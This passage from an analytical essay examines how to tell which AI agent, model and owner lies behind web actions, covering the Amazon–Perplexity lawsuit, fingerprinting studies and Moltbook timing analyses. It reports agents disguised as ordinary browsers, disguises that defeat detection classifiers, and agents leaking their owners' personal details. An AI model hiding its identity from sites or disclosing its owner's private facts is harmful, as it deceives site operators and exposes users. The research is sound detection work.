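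Compulsory identification would also give websites more power over their visitors' choice of software. A shop that can recognise an agent can refuse it, including for commercial reasons. When Amazon tried to keep out a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity, Perplexity said that Amazon objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

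Supporters can reply that a credential need not reveal a name. The bank could give the traveller's agent a different code for each website, so that the hotel and the airline could not match their records, and it could disclose her identity only if a court ordered it to. Some credentials prove only one fact, such as that an adult is responsible for the agent. The rule could also cover only acts that affect others, such as purchases and contracts, and exempt reading.

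This answers much of the objection, though the issuer may still learn every website the agent visited. Some designs let a website check a credential without contacting the issuer, but they make it harder to cancel a grant quickly. A compulsory rule also mainly restricts people who obey it, since someone planning a fraud can omit the credential or buy a stolen one.

An observer can infer little from a missing credential until most honest agents carry one. If 10% of honest agents and 5% of abusive ones carried credentials, an abusive agent would be only about 1.06 times as likely as an honest one to lack one (95% against 90%). If 95% of honest agents and 20% of abusive ones carried them, an abusive agent would be 16 times as likely to lack one (80% against 5%). But once a missing credential is that suspicious, websites will turn away agents without one, and a voluntary scheme becomes close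 to compulsory. Building in privacy protections from the start therefore seems wiser than relying on people's freedom to opt out.

### Agents that look like ordinary browsers

Websites currently rely on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends when it requests a page and that names the browser. This is much weaker than a credential because nothing authenticates it, and any program can send the same string as Google Chrome. It is a self-report, with the same weaknesses as an email in which an agent says whom it works for.

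Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting in court over such a string. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a customer's instructions. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity then broke the agreement by disguising the agent as ordinary Chrome. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that a district court ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to stop for the time being.

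On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted that order. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because its servers direct the Assistant. Perplexity said that the Assistant is software with no intent beyond its user's instructions.

Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, sided with Perplexity on the facts before the court. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, and the servers send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The Assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user is the one accessing Amazon. The digital-rights group EFF, which had urged the court to adopt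 this reading, called it legally and technically correct.

Earlier cases gave the court only partial guidance. In 2016 it had held Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, but the court had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In 2022 a district court had found no liability for a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook showed its users, whereas the Assistant actively navigates Amazon's site. Smith also noted that ambiguous criminal laws must be read in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could turn customers who used the Assistant into criminals.

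In the terms used earlier, the court relied on authority to decide who accessed Amazon, while Amazon relied on control. The ruling covers only "access" under the two hacking laws. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether on other facts it might control the Assistant enough to gain access itself. It expressly leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. It does not settle the companies' dispute over whether Perplexity deliberately changed the user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

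The case also reverses the usual problem, which Shevlin faced, of knowing that one is dealing with an agent but not whose it is. Amazon knows who the customer is because she is logged in to her account, but a disguised agent hides that software is making the clicks and which company controls it. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a similar case, in which the coding assistant Cursor updates someone's blog under that person's name and not its own. A reader who attributes the post to the blog's owner has the right principal but may be wrong about who wrote it.

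Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" in its filing (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

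Amazon had by then also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that such details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. That may protect the password from the agent, but it does not help Amazon tell the agent from the customer, because anyone who logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer. A password also lacks the spending limit and expiry date that a signed grant would carry.

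Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is still going. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Perplexity presumably cannot say that a customer was using the tool when its employees did those acts. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

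Amazon could notice the Assistant without Perplexity's cooperation. It had identified and blocked the software at least once before, and its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect it again.

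## Identifying the agent's model, software and owner from its traits

An agent can copy Chrome's user-agent string, but other traces, such as the timing of its clicks, are harder to disguise. A fingerprint is a recurring pattern in an agent's actions or traffic that distinguishes it from other agents. In 2026 several research groups measured how well fingerprints identify an agent's model or harness. Another group compared thousands of agents with their owners, which is relevant to the harder question of whether an agent's habits can reveal its owner.

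### What a website can record

When the traveller's agent opens a hotel's booking page, its browser and the hotel's server must first agree on how to encrypt the connection. The browser begins this exchange, called the TLS handshake, by sending a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Different software sends different lists, so the server can often tell a real browser from a simple script before sending any of the page.

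When the browser then requests the page, it sends short labelled lines of text called headers. One is the user-agent string, and others give the visitor's preferred language or indicate whether a click or an embedded image triggered the request. Software that assembles its own headers can produce combinations that no ordinary browser would send. For instance, one header may identify the browser as Microsoft Edge while another identifies it as "headless" Chrome, a version that runs without a visible window.

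Once the page is open, a script on it can log and time every click, keystroke, scroll and mouse movement. An agent that works from screenshots has to move the pointer to a form field and type the text letter by letter, while one that reads the page's code can fill in the field without any keystrokes. The pauses between actions are also informative, because the agent has to wait while its model decides what to do next.

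Researchers turn these traits into a row of numbers for each visit, called features, such as the average gap between requests, the share of requests with no language header, and the distance the pointer travelled. They collect many visits from known agents and train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the agent from the numbers.

### Six agents on a test website

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a seven-page website to bring out such differences. Three pages were newsletter forms, two of which looked identical although only one worked. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel. Another had a quiz whose buttons carried hidden labels that did not match the visible answers. The last page had a button that took up to three seconds to respond.

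They tested six agents. Three were the open-source harnesses AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all running GPT-5.4-mini. The other three were the computer-use agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT), each running its own company's model. Each agent followed the same written instructions 30 times, visiting the pages in a fixed order. Thirty people did the same tasks. Three conventional crawlers, which follow links and copy pages without a language model, made 30 visits each.

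The researchers computed almost 190 features per visit, 108 of which described actions on the page. Their classifier used Extra Trees, a method that combines the predictions of 200 partly random decision trees, though they call it simply a decision tree. Each tree sorts a visit through a series of tests, such as whether the pointer traveled more than 150 pixels. In each of 30 rounds, they trained the classifier on 29 visits by each visitor and tested it on the remaining one.

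They report accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of visits labelled "Gemini" that came from Gemini. Recall (R) is the share of Gemini's visits that the classifier labelled "Gemini".

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A macro F1 is the average of these scores over all the candidates. The results for complete visits were as follows.

| Features used | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
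| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.85 |
| Handshake | 76.7% | 0.74 |
| Headers | 82.0% | 0.79 |
| Actions on the page | 100% | 1.00 |
| All four together | 100% | 1.00 |

Actions on the page alone were enough for a perfect score on the six agents and the human visitors. The paper's list of contributions also includes the crawlers, but the researchers left them out of the last two rows because crawlers do not run the logging script. This makes little practical difference, since the handshake and headers already identified every crawler.

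The network features worked well for some agents and failed for others. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent headers that contradicted one another in ways a real browser's would not. AutoGen usually named two different browsers in the same request. But Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical handshakes and headers, and the classifier labeled no Gemini visits correctly when given only the handshakes or only the headers. It could tell the three apart by their mouse movements and keystrokes. Skyvern's headers were the closest to a person's, but it filled in forms without pressing any keys.

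A website may want to recognise an agent before the visit is over. All the features together gave a macro F1 of just over 60% after only three requests, which is fewer than loading one ordinary page often takes. The handshake and headers provide most of the identifying information at this stage, since the agent has hardly done anything yet. Timing helps little because a few gaps between requests do not show an agent's usual pace.

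The perfect score is based on 210 visits. A classifier with a true error rate of 1.4% would still get all 210 right about 5% of the time, so the result does not rule out an error rate of about 1%. The bigger uncertainty is whether the result would hold on other websites. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the pointer. These clues work very well on a website built to produce them, but most shops have no such pages.

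Some features may also have identified the computer instead of the agent. The order of encryption methods, for example, probably depends on the machine's processor. All the human participants used one laptop, so the network features that seemed to identify people may partly have identified that laptop. To check, Kang and colleagues removed features that could reveal the machine. The F1 score fell to 0.71 for the handshake and 0.74 for the headers, but stayed at 1.00 for actions on the page.

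### Separating the model from the harness

The three open-source agents in that experiment shared a model, but the classifier could still tell them apart, so the harness must also affect their behavior in identifiable ways. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) did the reverse and ran 14 models in one harness, Midscene.js. Each model answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. A script recorded what the agents did on the page, and the researchers deliberately ignored network data.

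The highest reported F1 for identifying a model was 96%, for the most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of four sets of tasks. The lowest for any model on any set was 45%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Averaged over the four sets, the macro F1 rose from 0.27 after 10 recorded events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, and was about 0.75 for complete visits.

The most useful features measured tempo, such as how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. This is a little worrying because tempo also depends on the computers that run the model. The researchers changed the serving software for three models and found that the classifier still worked well, but did not change the processor type or server location.

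They then tested the same models in a second harness. A classifier trained on visits through one harness performed close to chance on visits through the other. When they trained it on visits through both, the macro F1 recovered to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier had apparently learned how each model behaves in a particular harness, rather than habits the model keeps in every harness. Recognising 14 models in 10 harnesses may therefore require examples of all 140 combinations.

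### Asking questions and setting tasks

A website can also identify an agent's model by asking it questions, instead of waiting for revealing clicks. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) identifies models by their preferences. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20. CAPTA presents several multiple-choice questions of this kind as if they were a CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to keep out bots.

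The method is a direct use of likelihood ratios. Beforehand, the researchers put each question to each model many times and count the answers. If a model chose an option c times in T trials, and the question has J options, they estimate the probability that it will choose that option again as

(c + 1) / (T + J)

The added 1 keeps the estimate above zero for answers the model has not yet given. Suppose one model chose red in all 50 trials of a seven-option question, and another never did. The estimates are 51/57 and 1/57, so a single answer of "red" favours the first model by 51 to 1. Three such answers, to independent questions that separate the two models equally well, would favour it by more than 130,000 to 1. In practice, many questions are less decisive because several models often give the same answer.

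With ten questions, CAPTA identified the right model among 25 candidates 99.0% of the time. When seven of the models ran in four popular agent programs, accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with thirty. The worst result with ten answers was 67%, for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, and Yan and colleagues think this may have changed the model's choices. So the agent program affects accuracy here too, though much less than it did for clicks.

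Asking the agent which model it runs on works far worse. The researchers asked each of the 25 models ten times, and only 8% of the answers named the exact model. All ten answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash were GPT-4o mini.

The way a coding agent goes about a job can also identify its model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, consider a customer who pays for one model and suspects that the service is secretly supplying another. The customer gives the agent small programming tasks with a complication, such as a test that fails once for no good reason or an old test that contradicts the instructions. Some models investigate the failure, while others just try again. Across 24 models, the method picked the right one between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the harness, but it needed a separate set of reference examples for each of the three harnesses.

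This method suits a customer who runs the harness on her own computer and can see every command. Someone who receives finished code from a stranger's agent sees much less. Two agents can deliver the same fix even if one tested it carefully and the other did not test it at all.

### Agents that are not on the list

Most of the high scores come from closed sets, where the right answer is always one of the candidates. On the open web, agents from outside the candidate set are common. If a seventh agent had visited the website that Kang and colleagues built, their classifier would have mislabeled it as one of the other six.

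Three of the studies tested what happens when a model is missing from the list. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and measured whether the classifier rated its visits as less familiar than those of the other 13. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when it was on the list, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at detecting it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks.

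The coding method achieved about 80% balanced accuracy when the test included unlisted models from the same families. CAPTA did better. With 20 models on the list and 5 off it, it rejected about 90% of answers from the unlisted models and correctly identified about 95% of those from the listed ones. It needed 30 questions to do this. Adjusting it to reject more of the unlisted models also made it reject more of the listed ones.

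A new version of a model creates the same problem. For example, Kang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, and Wang and colleagues tested Sonnet 5.5. Kang and colleagues did not check whether a classifier trained on one version recognises the next, but they expect accuracy to decline as agents change. CAPTA treats each new version as a new model. The extra questions cost only $5 to $17 in fees per model, but someone has to run them for every new version. Similar versions can also be hard to tell apart. With ten questions, CAPTA mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 6% of cases.

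A classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on one kind of task did poorly on another, even on the same website. Training it on several kinds of task restored most of the accuracy. A shop that sees many ordinary visits could collect such varied training data, but it would need to know which agent made each visit, and it usually doesn't know this for a stranger's agent.

Operators can also try to disguise their agents. Kang and colleagues argue, without testing it, that a convincing disguise would take a lot of effort because it would have to be consistent across the network traffic, the timing and the actions on the page. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two simple disguises, and each greatly reduced the accuracy of a classifier that had not been trained on it. Retraining the classifier on disguised visits restored most of the accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which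 a provider could train a weaker model to copy another model's fingerprint.

### How little the model says about the owner

Even a perfect fingerprint of the model and harness may leave many possible owners. The shopkeeper looking for Dana began with 10,000 suspects. If 3,000 of them use the same model, and 1,000 of those run it in the same harness, a classifier that never makes a mistake still leaves her with 1,000. Popular software can have far more users than this. Yan and colleagues report that OpenClaw has over 12.6 million downloads a month and that Cline, a coding agent, has over 5.9 million installations. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person can download a program many times, but that number is clearly large.

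The result is more useful for ruling suspects out. If the pestering agent runs on Gemini and Dana has only ever paid for Claude, this counts in her favour, although she could have switched models in a few minutes. It also helps when the software is rare. A company that has trained its own version of a model may be the only one that uses it, and a fingerprint of that version would then point to the company. (Somebody would need to have recorded the version's behaviour beforehand.)

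Kang and colleagues wanted to recognise Browser Use on any computer, so they removed features that gave clues about the particular computer. Someone looking for the owner would want to keep them. These features might show the shopkeeper that two visits came from the same installation, even if thousands of people run the same agent, but they would not give her a name.

People who browse for themselves are easier to tell apart. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people by Crichton and colleagues, in which browsing habits and browser details together identified individuals among 100,000 users with an F1 of 0.87. When an agent browses, the software produces the clicks and scrolls, so much of this personal pattern presumably disappears, though some of it may survive in what the agent looks for or writes about.

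### Whether agents resemble their owners

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, looked for such personal patterns on Moltbook, where owners verify their agents by posting from a Twitter account, which publicly links each agent to a person. The researchers collected posts from the site's first week and up to ten recent tweets from each owner. After excluding agents and owners with too little text, they had 10,659 agent-owner pairs.

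The researchers calculated 43 features of each agent's and each owner's writing. Six measured topics, such as how often the text mentioned cryptocurrency. Others measured moral and political values, emotional tone, and style, including capital letters and pronouns. The researchers then used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, to test whether owners who score high on a feature tend to have agents that also score high on it. The correlation is 1 if the owners and their agents rank in exactly the same order, and 0 if the two rankings have no overall tendency to rise or fall together.

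| Type of feature | Number | Statistically significant | Median correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 6 | 5 | 0.101 | 0.017–0.166 |
| Values | 7 | 6 | 0.043 | 0.023–0.087 |
| Emotional tone | 12 | 10 | 0.064 | 0.001–0.153 |
| Style | 18 | 16 | 0.077 | 0.002–0.174 |

The last two columns ignore whether a correlation is positive or negative. Agents significantly resembled their owners on 37 of the 43 features. The resemblance was strongest in the use of capital letters, followed by talk of cryptocurrency. Agents did not noticeably copy their owners' use of hashtags or expressions of joy. When the researchers randomly reassigned agents to owners 10,000 times, the real pairs were more alike than the shuffled ones on the same 37 features, so the interests that people on Moltbook share do not fully explain the resemblance.

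The correlations are real but small, and a large sample can establish a resemblance that is too faint to identify anyone. Take capital letters, where the correlation is 0.174. If the feature follows a bell curve, an owner whose agent is in the upper half for capitals has a probability of

1/2 + arcsin(0.174)/π ≈ 56%

of being in the upper half too. Without any resemblance, it would be 50%. For a correlation of 0.067, the median over all 43 features, the probability is 52%.

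Combining the features helps less than one might hope. Luo and colleagues gave each agent-owner pair an overall resemblance score based on all 43 features. The scores averaged 0.070, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.253. Randomly matched pairs should average about zero. If their scores vary as much as those of the real pairs, and both follow a bell curve, an agent's real owner would score higher than a randomly chosen person only about 58% of the time. On average, about 4,500 of the other 10,658 people would resemble the agent more than its owner does.

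The results on resemblance and disclosure do not include a re-identification rate, the share of agents that someone could match to the right owner without being told. The researchers did not need to match them, since Moltbook had already published the links. A method designed for the purpose could probably beat the rough estimate above by giving more weight to the most informative features. More text would also help, since half of the agents had written at most two posts and ten tweets are a poor sample of how a person writes. But a method would have to do far better before it could identify one person among this many from an agent's style.

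The paper is inconsistent about when the tweets were written. According to its introduction, the owners' Twitter histories strictly predate their agents, so the agents cannot have influenced the owners. But according to the data section, the researchers took each owner's latest tweets as of 7 February 2026, without excluding those written after the agent was created. Moltbook had opened on 28 January, so some of the tweets may have been written when the agent was already posting. An owner might have tweeted about a subject the agent had raised, or let the agent draft a tweet. The researchers removed the standard tweets that owners use to claim an agent, but this would not remove tweets that the agent had influenced or drafted.

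The direction of influence matters less to an observer who only wants to match an agent to a person, because either direction makes the two more alike. But it affects how widely the result applies. If part of the resemblance comes from tweets about the agent or written by it, an agent would resemble its owner less when the owner never mentions it in public.

It is also unclear why agents resemble their owners. Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, because an OpenClaw agent can hold long conversations with its owner and read files on the owner's computer. They also note that the resemblance is about as strong among the half of agents that have no public biography. This is only modest evidence, because an agent without a public biography may still have a private file in which its owner describes its personality. The researchers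 accept that they cannot rule this out.

An observer should distinguish habits that an agent absorbs by accident, which are hard for its owner to hide, from a personality that the owner writes on purpose, which may be nothing like the owner.

### What agents give away

Agents reveal more about their owners through the facts they state than through their style. Luo and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Haiku, read all 44,588 posts by the agents in their sample and flag those that revealed personal information about the owner. They ignored types of information that already appeared in the agent's public biography. By this measure, 34.6% of the agents disclosed such information at least once.

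Most of the disclosed information was fairly mundane. About 27% of the agents revealed something about their owner's work, 12% about the owner's location, around 4% about money and 1% about health. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the flagged posts and judged that 12% of the flags were wrong even when Claude Haiku was highly confident. The 34.6% includes only these high-confidence flags. The researchers also found a few disclosures that Claude Haiku had missed.

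One or two facts about an agent's owner can identify them when dozens of stylistic features cannot. Suppose an agent mentions its owner's city, where one owner in 200 lives, and the owner's profession, which one owner in 20 shares. If both facts are true and unrelated to each other, they narrow 10,659 people to about three. One agent disclosed something even more specific when it described a morning report for its owner that included the App Store ranking of his ski-tracking app, and named the app. That name could identify him, because an app store normally lists an app's developer.

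Agents that more closely resembled their owners were slightly more likely to disclose something. After controlling for differences such as the number of posts, an increase of one standard deviation in the resemblance score was associated with a rise of 1.32 percentage points in the probability of disclosure, which averaged 34.6%. The increase was 3.40 points among owners with the full ten tweets, perhaps because their resemblance scores were more accurate.

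The number of posts is a better guide for someone trying to identify an owner. Among agents with at least five posts, 48% had disclosed something, so an observer who has learned nothing from two posts may only need to read more.

Like an agent's claims about whom it works for, these disclosures can be false. A model may invent a human with a job and a family to fit a story. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the more intimate details may be invented. They describe the disclosures as unintended, partly because 47% of the posts that contained them were negative or mocking about the owner. The tone is some evidence for this, but some owners may enjoy having a rude agent. A fact that the observer can check against an independent record, such as the developer's name in an app store, is much stronger evidence than one that appears only in the agent's posts.

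### Clues in encrypted traffic

An observer who cannot read an agent's encrypted messages can sometimes still learn about its user, because encryption usually does not hide when a message was sent or roughly how large it is. An agent that searches the web, reads a few pages and writes a summary produces a different pattern of message times and sizes from one that edits a spreadsheet.

According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Yixiang Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used patterns in encrypted traffic to infer what an agent was doing, which agent application it was, and then attributes of the user. The last step is plausible because people use agents for different things. Someone whose agent does legal research every working day is more likely to be a lawyer than someone whose agent plans meals.

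Such an attribute describes a group of people, so it narrows a search as a disclosed profession does, though with less certainty. The method also requires access to the traffic between the user and the agent, which the user's internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network might see. Such an observer often already knows whose connection it is, and learns something new about that person. Shevlin, who had only an email, could not have seen this traffic.

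## Telling whether a person directed the act

Someone can know who owns an agent without knowing whether the owner ordered what it did. This became a public puzzle in early 2026 with Moltbook, the social network where Luo and colleagues compared agents with their owners. Within days of its opening on 28 January, agents there seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity". Whether it deserved that description depended largely on whether the agents or their owners had chosen the subjects.

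### How posts reach Moltbook

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on each other's posts and vote. Many of them run in OpenClaw, which has a scheduler called the heartbeat that wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a list of recurring tasks. If the owner has added Moltbook to that list, the agent reads recent posts, decides whether to write anything, and goes dormant until the next check. The site's instructions at first set the interval between checks at four hours or more.

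A post can also start with a person. An owner can tell the agent to post immediately, on a given subject or in exact words. Someone can also bypass the agent and send a post to Moltbook's servers with the agent's access key. For a while strangers could do this too, because Moltbook had left its database open. The security firm Wiz found the keys of about 1.5 million agents there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says such flaws helped create "attribution fog".

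Wiz also found that about 17,000 people controlled those 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. That average is misleading for the agents that took part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted only about 185,000 agents that posted or commented, 12% of those registered. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li of Tsinghua University found 18,651 owner accounts on X (formerly Twitter) in a dataset of 55,932 agents, an average of at most three agents per account. But 31% of the accounts had no followers and another 7% had names that looked machine-generated, so one person may have held several accounts.

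*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for four signs that agents shared an operator: identical posts, activity in the same ten-minute periods, names that differed only by a number, and agents replying to themselves. About 14% of 27,270 agents showed at least one sign. The signs are rough, since agents run by different people can post the same template. Still, if one person runs a hundred agents, their posts on the same theme may all reflect one decision.

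### Measuring how regular an agent is

Li uses the heartbeat to estimate which agents acted on their own. An agent that posts only when its scheduler wakes it should leave fairly even gaps between posts. An owner who prompts it whenever an idea comes up will break that rhythm. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the average. Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4.2, 3.8 and 4 hours, and another leaves gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 15 hours. Both average 4 hours. The first agent's gaps have a standard deviation of 0.14 hours, so their CoV is 0.04. The second agent's gaps have a standard deviation of 6.35 hours, so their CoV is 1.6.

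Li classifies values below 0.5 as autonomous, values above 1.0 as human-influenced, and anything between as unclear. The calculation excludes comments because agents often write them in response to others rather than on a schedule.

The dataset covers 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Only 9,838 agents (18%) had made the five posts that the method requires. It classified 15.3% of these agents as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

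Li then searched for the first agent to use the keywords for each of six subjects that had made headlines. Li also compared how common each subject was before and after the site's temporary shutdown at the start of February.

| Subject | Timing of the first agent's posts | Fall in the subject's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
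| "Crustafarianism", the crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with an agent whose timing looked autonomous. Li concludes that the headlines were mostly about people performing through their agents.

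The falls in share only weakly support this. Li calls a subject human-seeded if the first agent's CoV was above 1.0 or if the subject's share fell by more than half. Talk of "my human" meets the second condition, but Li attributes it to the site because Moltbook's instructions contain the phrase. Its share fell further than those of three of the four subjects that Li attributes to people. Subjects also go out of fashion, so a share could fall this much even if nobody had ordered the earlier posts.

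The evidence from the first agents is also weak. An agent's CoV describes its whole record, not the individual post. The keywords for consciousness included the common words "awareness" and "existence", and the first post to match the keywords discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li finds this post "consistent with careful human composition", but current language models could write such a post unaided.

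### Irregular agents that nobody prompted

A CoV of 1.0 is a poor threshold for telling whether a person directed the posts. If posts arrive at random, at a constant average rate, the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution. Its standard deviation equals its average, so the CoV is exactly 1. An owner who prompts the agent at random moments would produce this value, but so would an agent that responds to other agents' posts as they appear.

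Even an agent that wakes precisely on schedule can look irregular, because it does not have to post every time. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p, independently of what it did before. The average gap is then 1/p cycles and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p cycles, which gives

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its checks has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts at a quarter of them has a CoV of 0.87. Both are fully autonomous in this example, but both fall in the unclear range. An agent's CoV is below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. The method is therefore more likely to recognise an autonomous agent if the agent posts indiscriminately.

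Moltbook also changed the schedule while Li was collecting data. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses archived copies of the site's instructions to show that the interval between checks dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every check for two days before the change and two days after it would have 12 gaps of four hours and 96 of half an hour. Its CoV would be 1.24, so it would count as human-influenced even though it had only followed its instructions.

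Errors in the other direction are common among agents with few posts. If an owner prompts every post at completely random times, five posts will still give a CoV below 0.5 about 20% of the time, and the method would then label the agent autonomous.

Lewis (2026) gives the most direct reply to the study in *Autoreflection*. She accepts that a steady rhythm kept up day and night for a week can prove automation, but she treats an uneven rhythm only as evidence of a person, not proof. An agent may wake off schedule because another agent mentioned it, the site refused a request and it had to try again, or its owner shut the laptop or ran out of credit. Kang and colleagues add that the pace of web agents may change with the task.

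There is good evidence that irregular accounts can be automated. *Form Without Function* examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting in early March. Of these, 99 had a CoV well above 0.7, which the researchers class as irregular. But one agent had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and across all 100 agents about a quarter of the gaps were under a second, which is faster than a person could type. The researchers also found that the activity did not fit random arrivals. The agents worked in rapid bursts with long pauses between them, as a program does when it sends its output in batches. These figures include comments, so they do not directly test a method that uses only posts.

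Lewis also has evidence about Dominus, an agent that appears to have written the error-correction post that Li treats as the start of the consciousness craze. (Lewis gives the title of a Dominus post that matches Li's description.) On the night of 28 January, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so a program must have sent them. But Dominus's owner could still have suggested the subject of the post.

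### The shutdown as a test

Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, so he relies mainly on the shutdown. After Wiz reported the open database, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the irregular agents were the ones people were directing.

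However, the shutdown itself can make a regular agent look irregular. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown, has an average gap of 5.9 hours and a standard deviation of 8.5 hours, so its CoV is 1.44. It would count as human-influenced even though only the shutdown interrupted its schedule. The only gaps the study describes removing are those under one second.

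If the long gap from the shutdown stayed in the data, the test is partly circular. The gap would tend to give a high CoV to any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown, whoever wrote its posts, but it would not affect agents that joined afterwards. The first agents back were probably mostly old ones, since their owners already had everything installed, so they would look more irregular than the rest even if the method measured nothing about human direction.

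Li also cites the opposite pattern as support. In the three days after the restart, the study classed 47.9% of agents as autonomous, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li says this happened because scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and so resumed before people re-engaged. This explanation contradicts the claim that irregular agents returned first and the statement that every agent needed a new key. The shutdown did not test the method if either order of return would have confirmed it.

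One explanation for the conflict is that the 47.9% comes from a short period after the shutdown, which excludes the long gap. Over the whole two weeks, the autonomous share was only 15.3%. But short periods also hide slower changes of pace, as Li points out, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference the shutdown caused. Recalculating the two-week figures without that gap would show this.

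Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The study's stated start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart, not 44. A 68-hour gap would raise the regular agent's CoV to 1.93. Another passage puts the start on 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. But Lewis quotes a Moltbook post from 2 February, Li's data includes 101 comments that four very active accounts posted that day, and *Form Without Function* reports a spike in activity around then. Either the closure was partial or the dates are wrong. Li says in a closing note that the work took under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors.

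### Signals that did not match

Li also compared timing with two other signals that "should correlate with human influence". One was content, such as promotional language or phrases like "done" and "completed" that suggest an agent is reporting on a task. The other was the owner's X account, including its number of followers. Both scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association with timing) to 1 (perfect association), and neither association was statistically significant.

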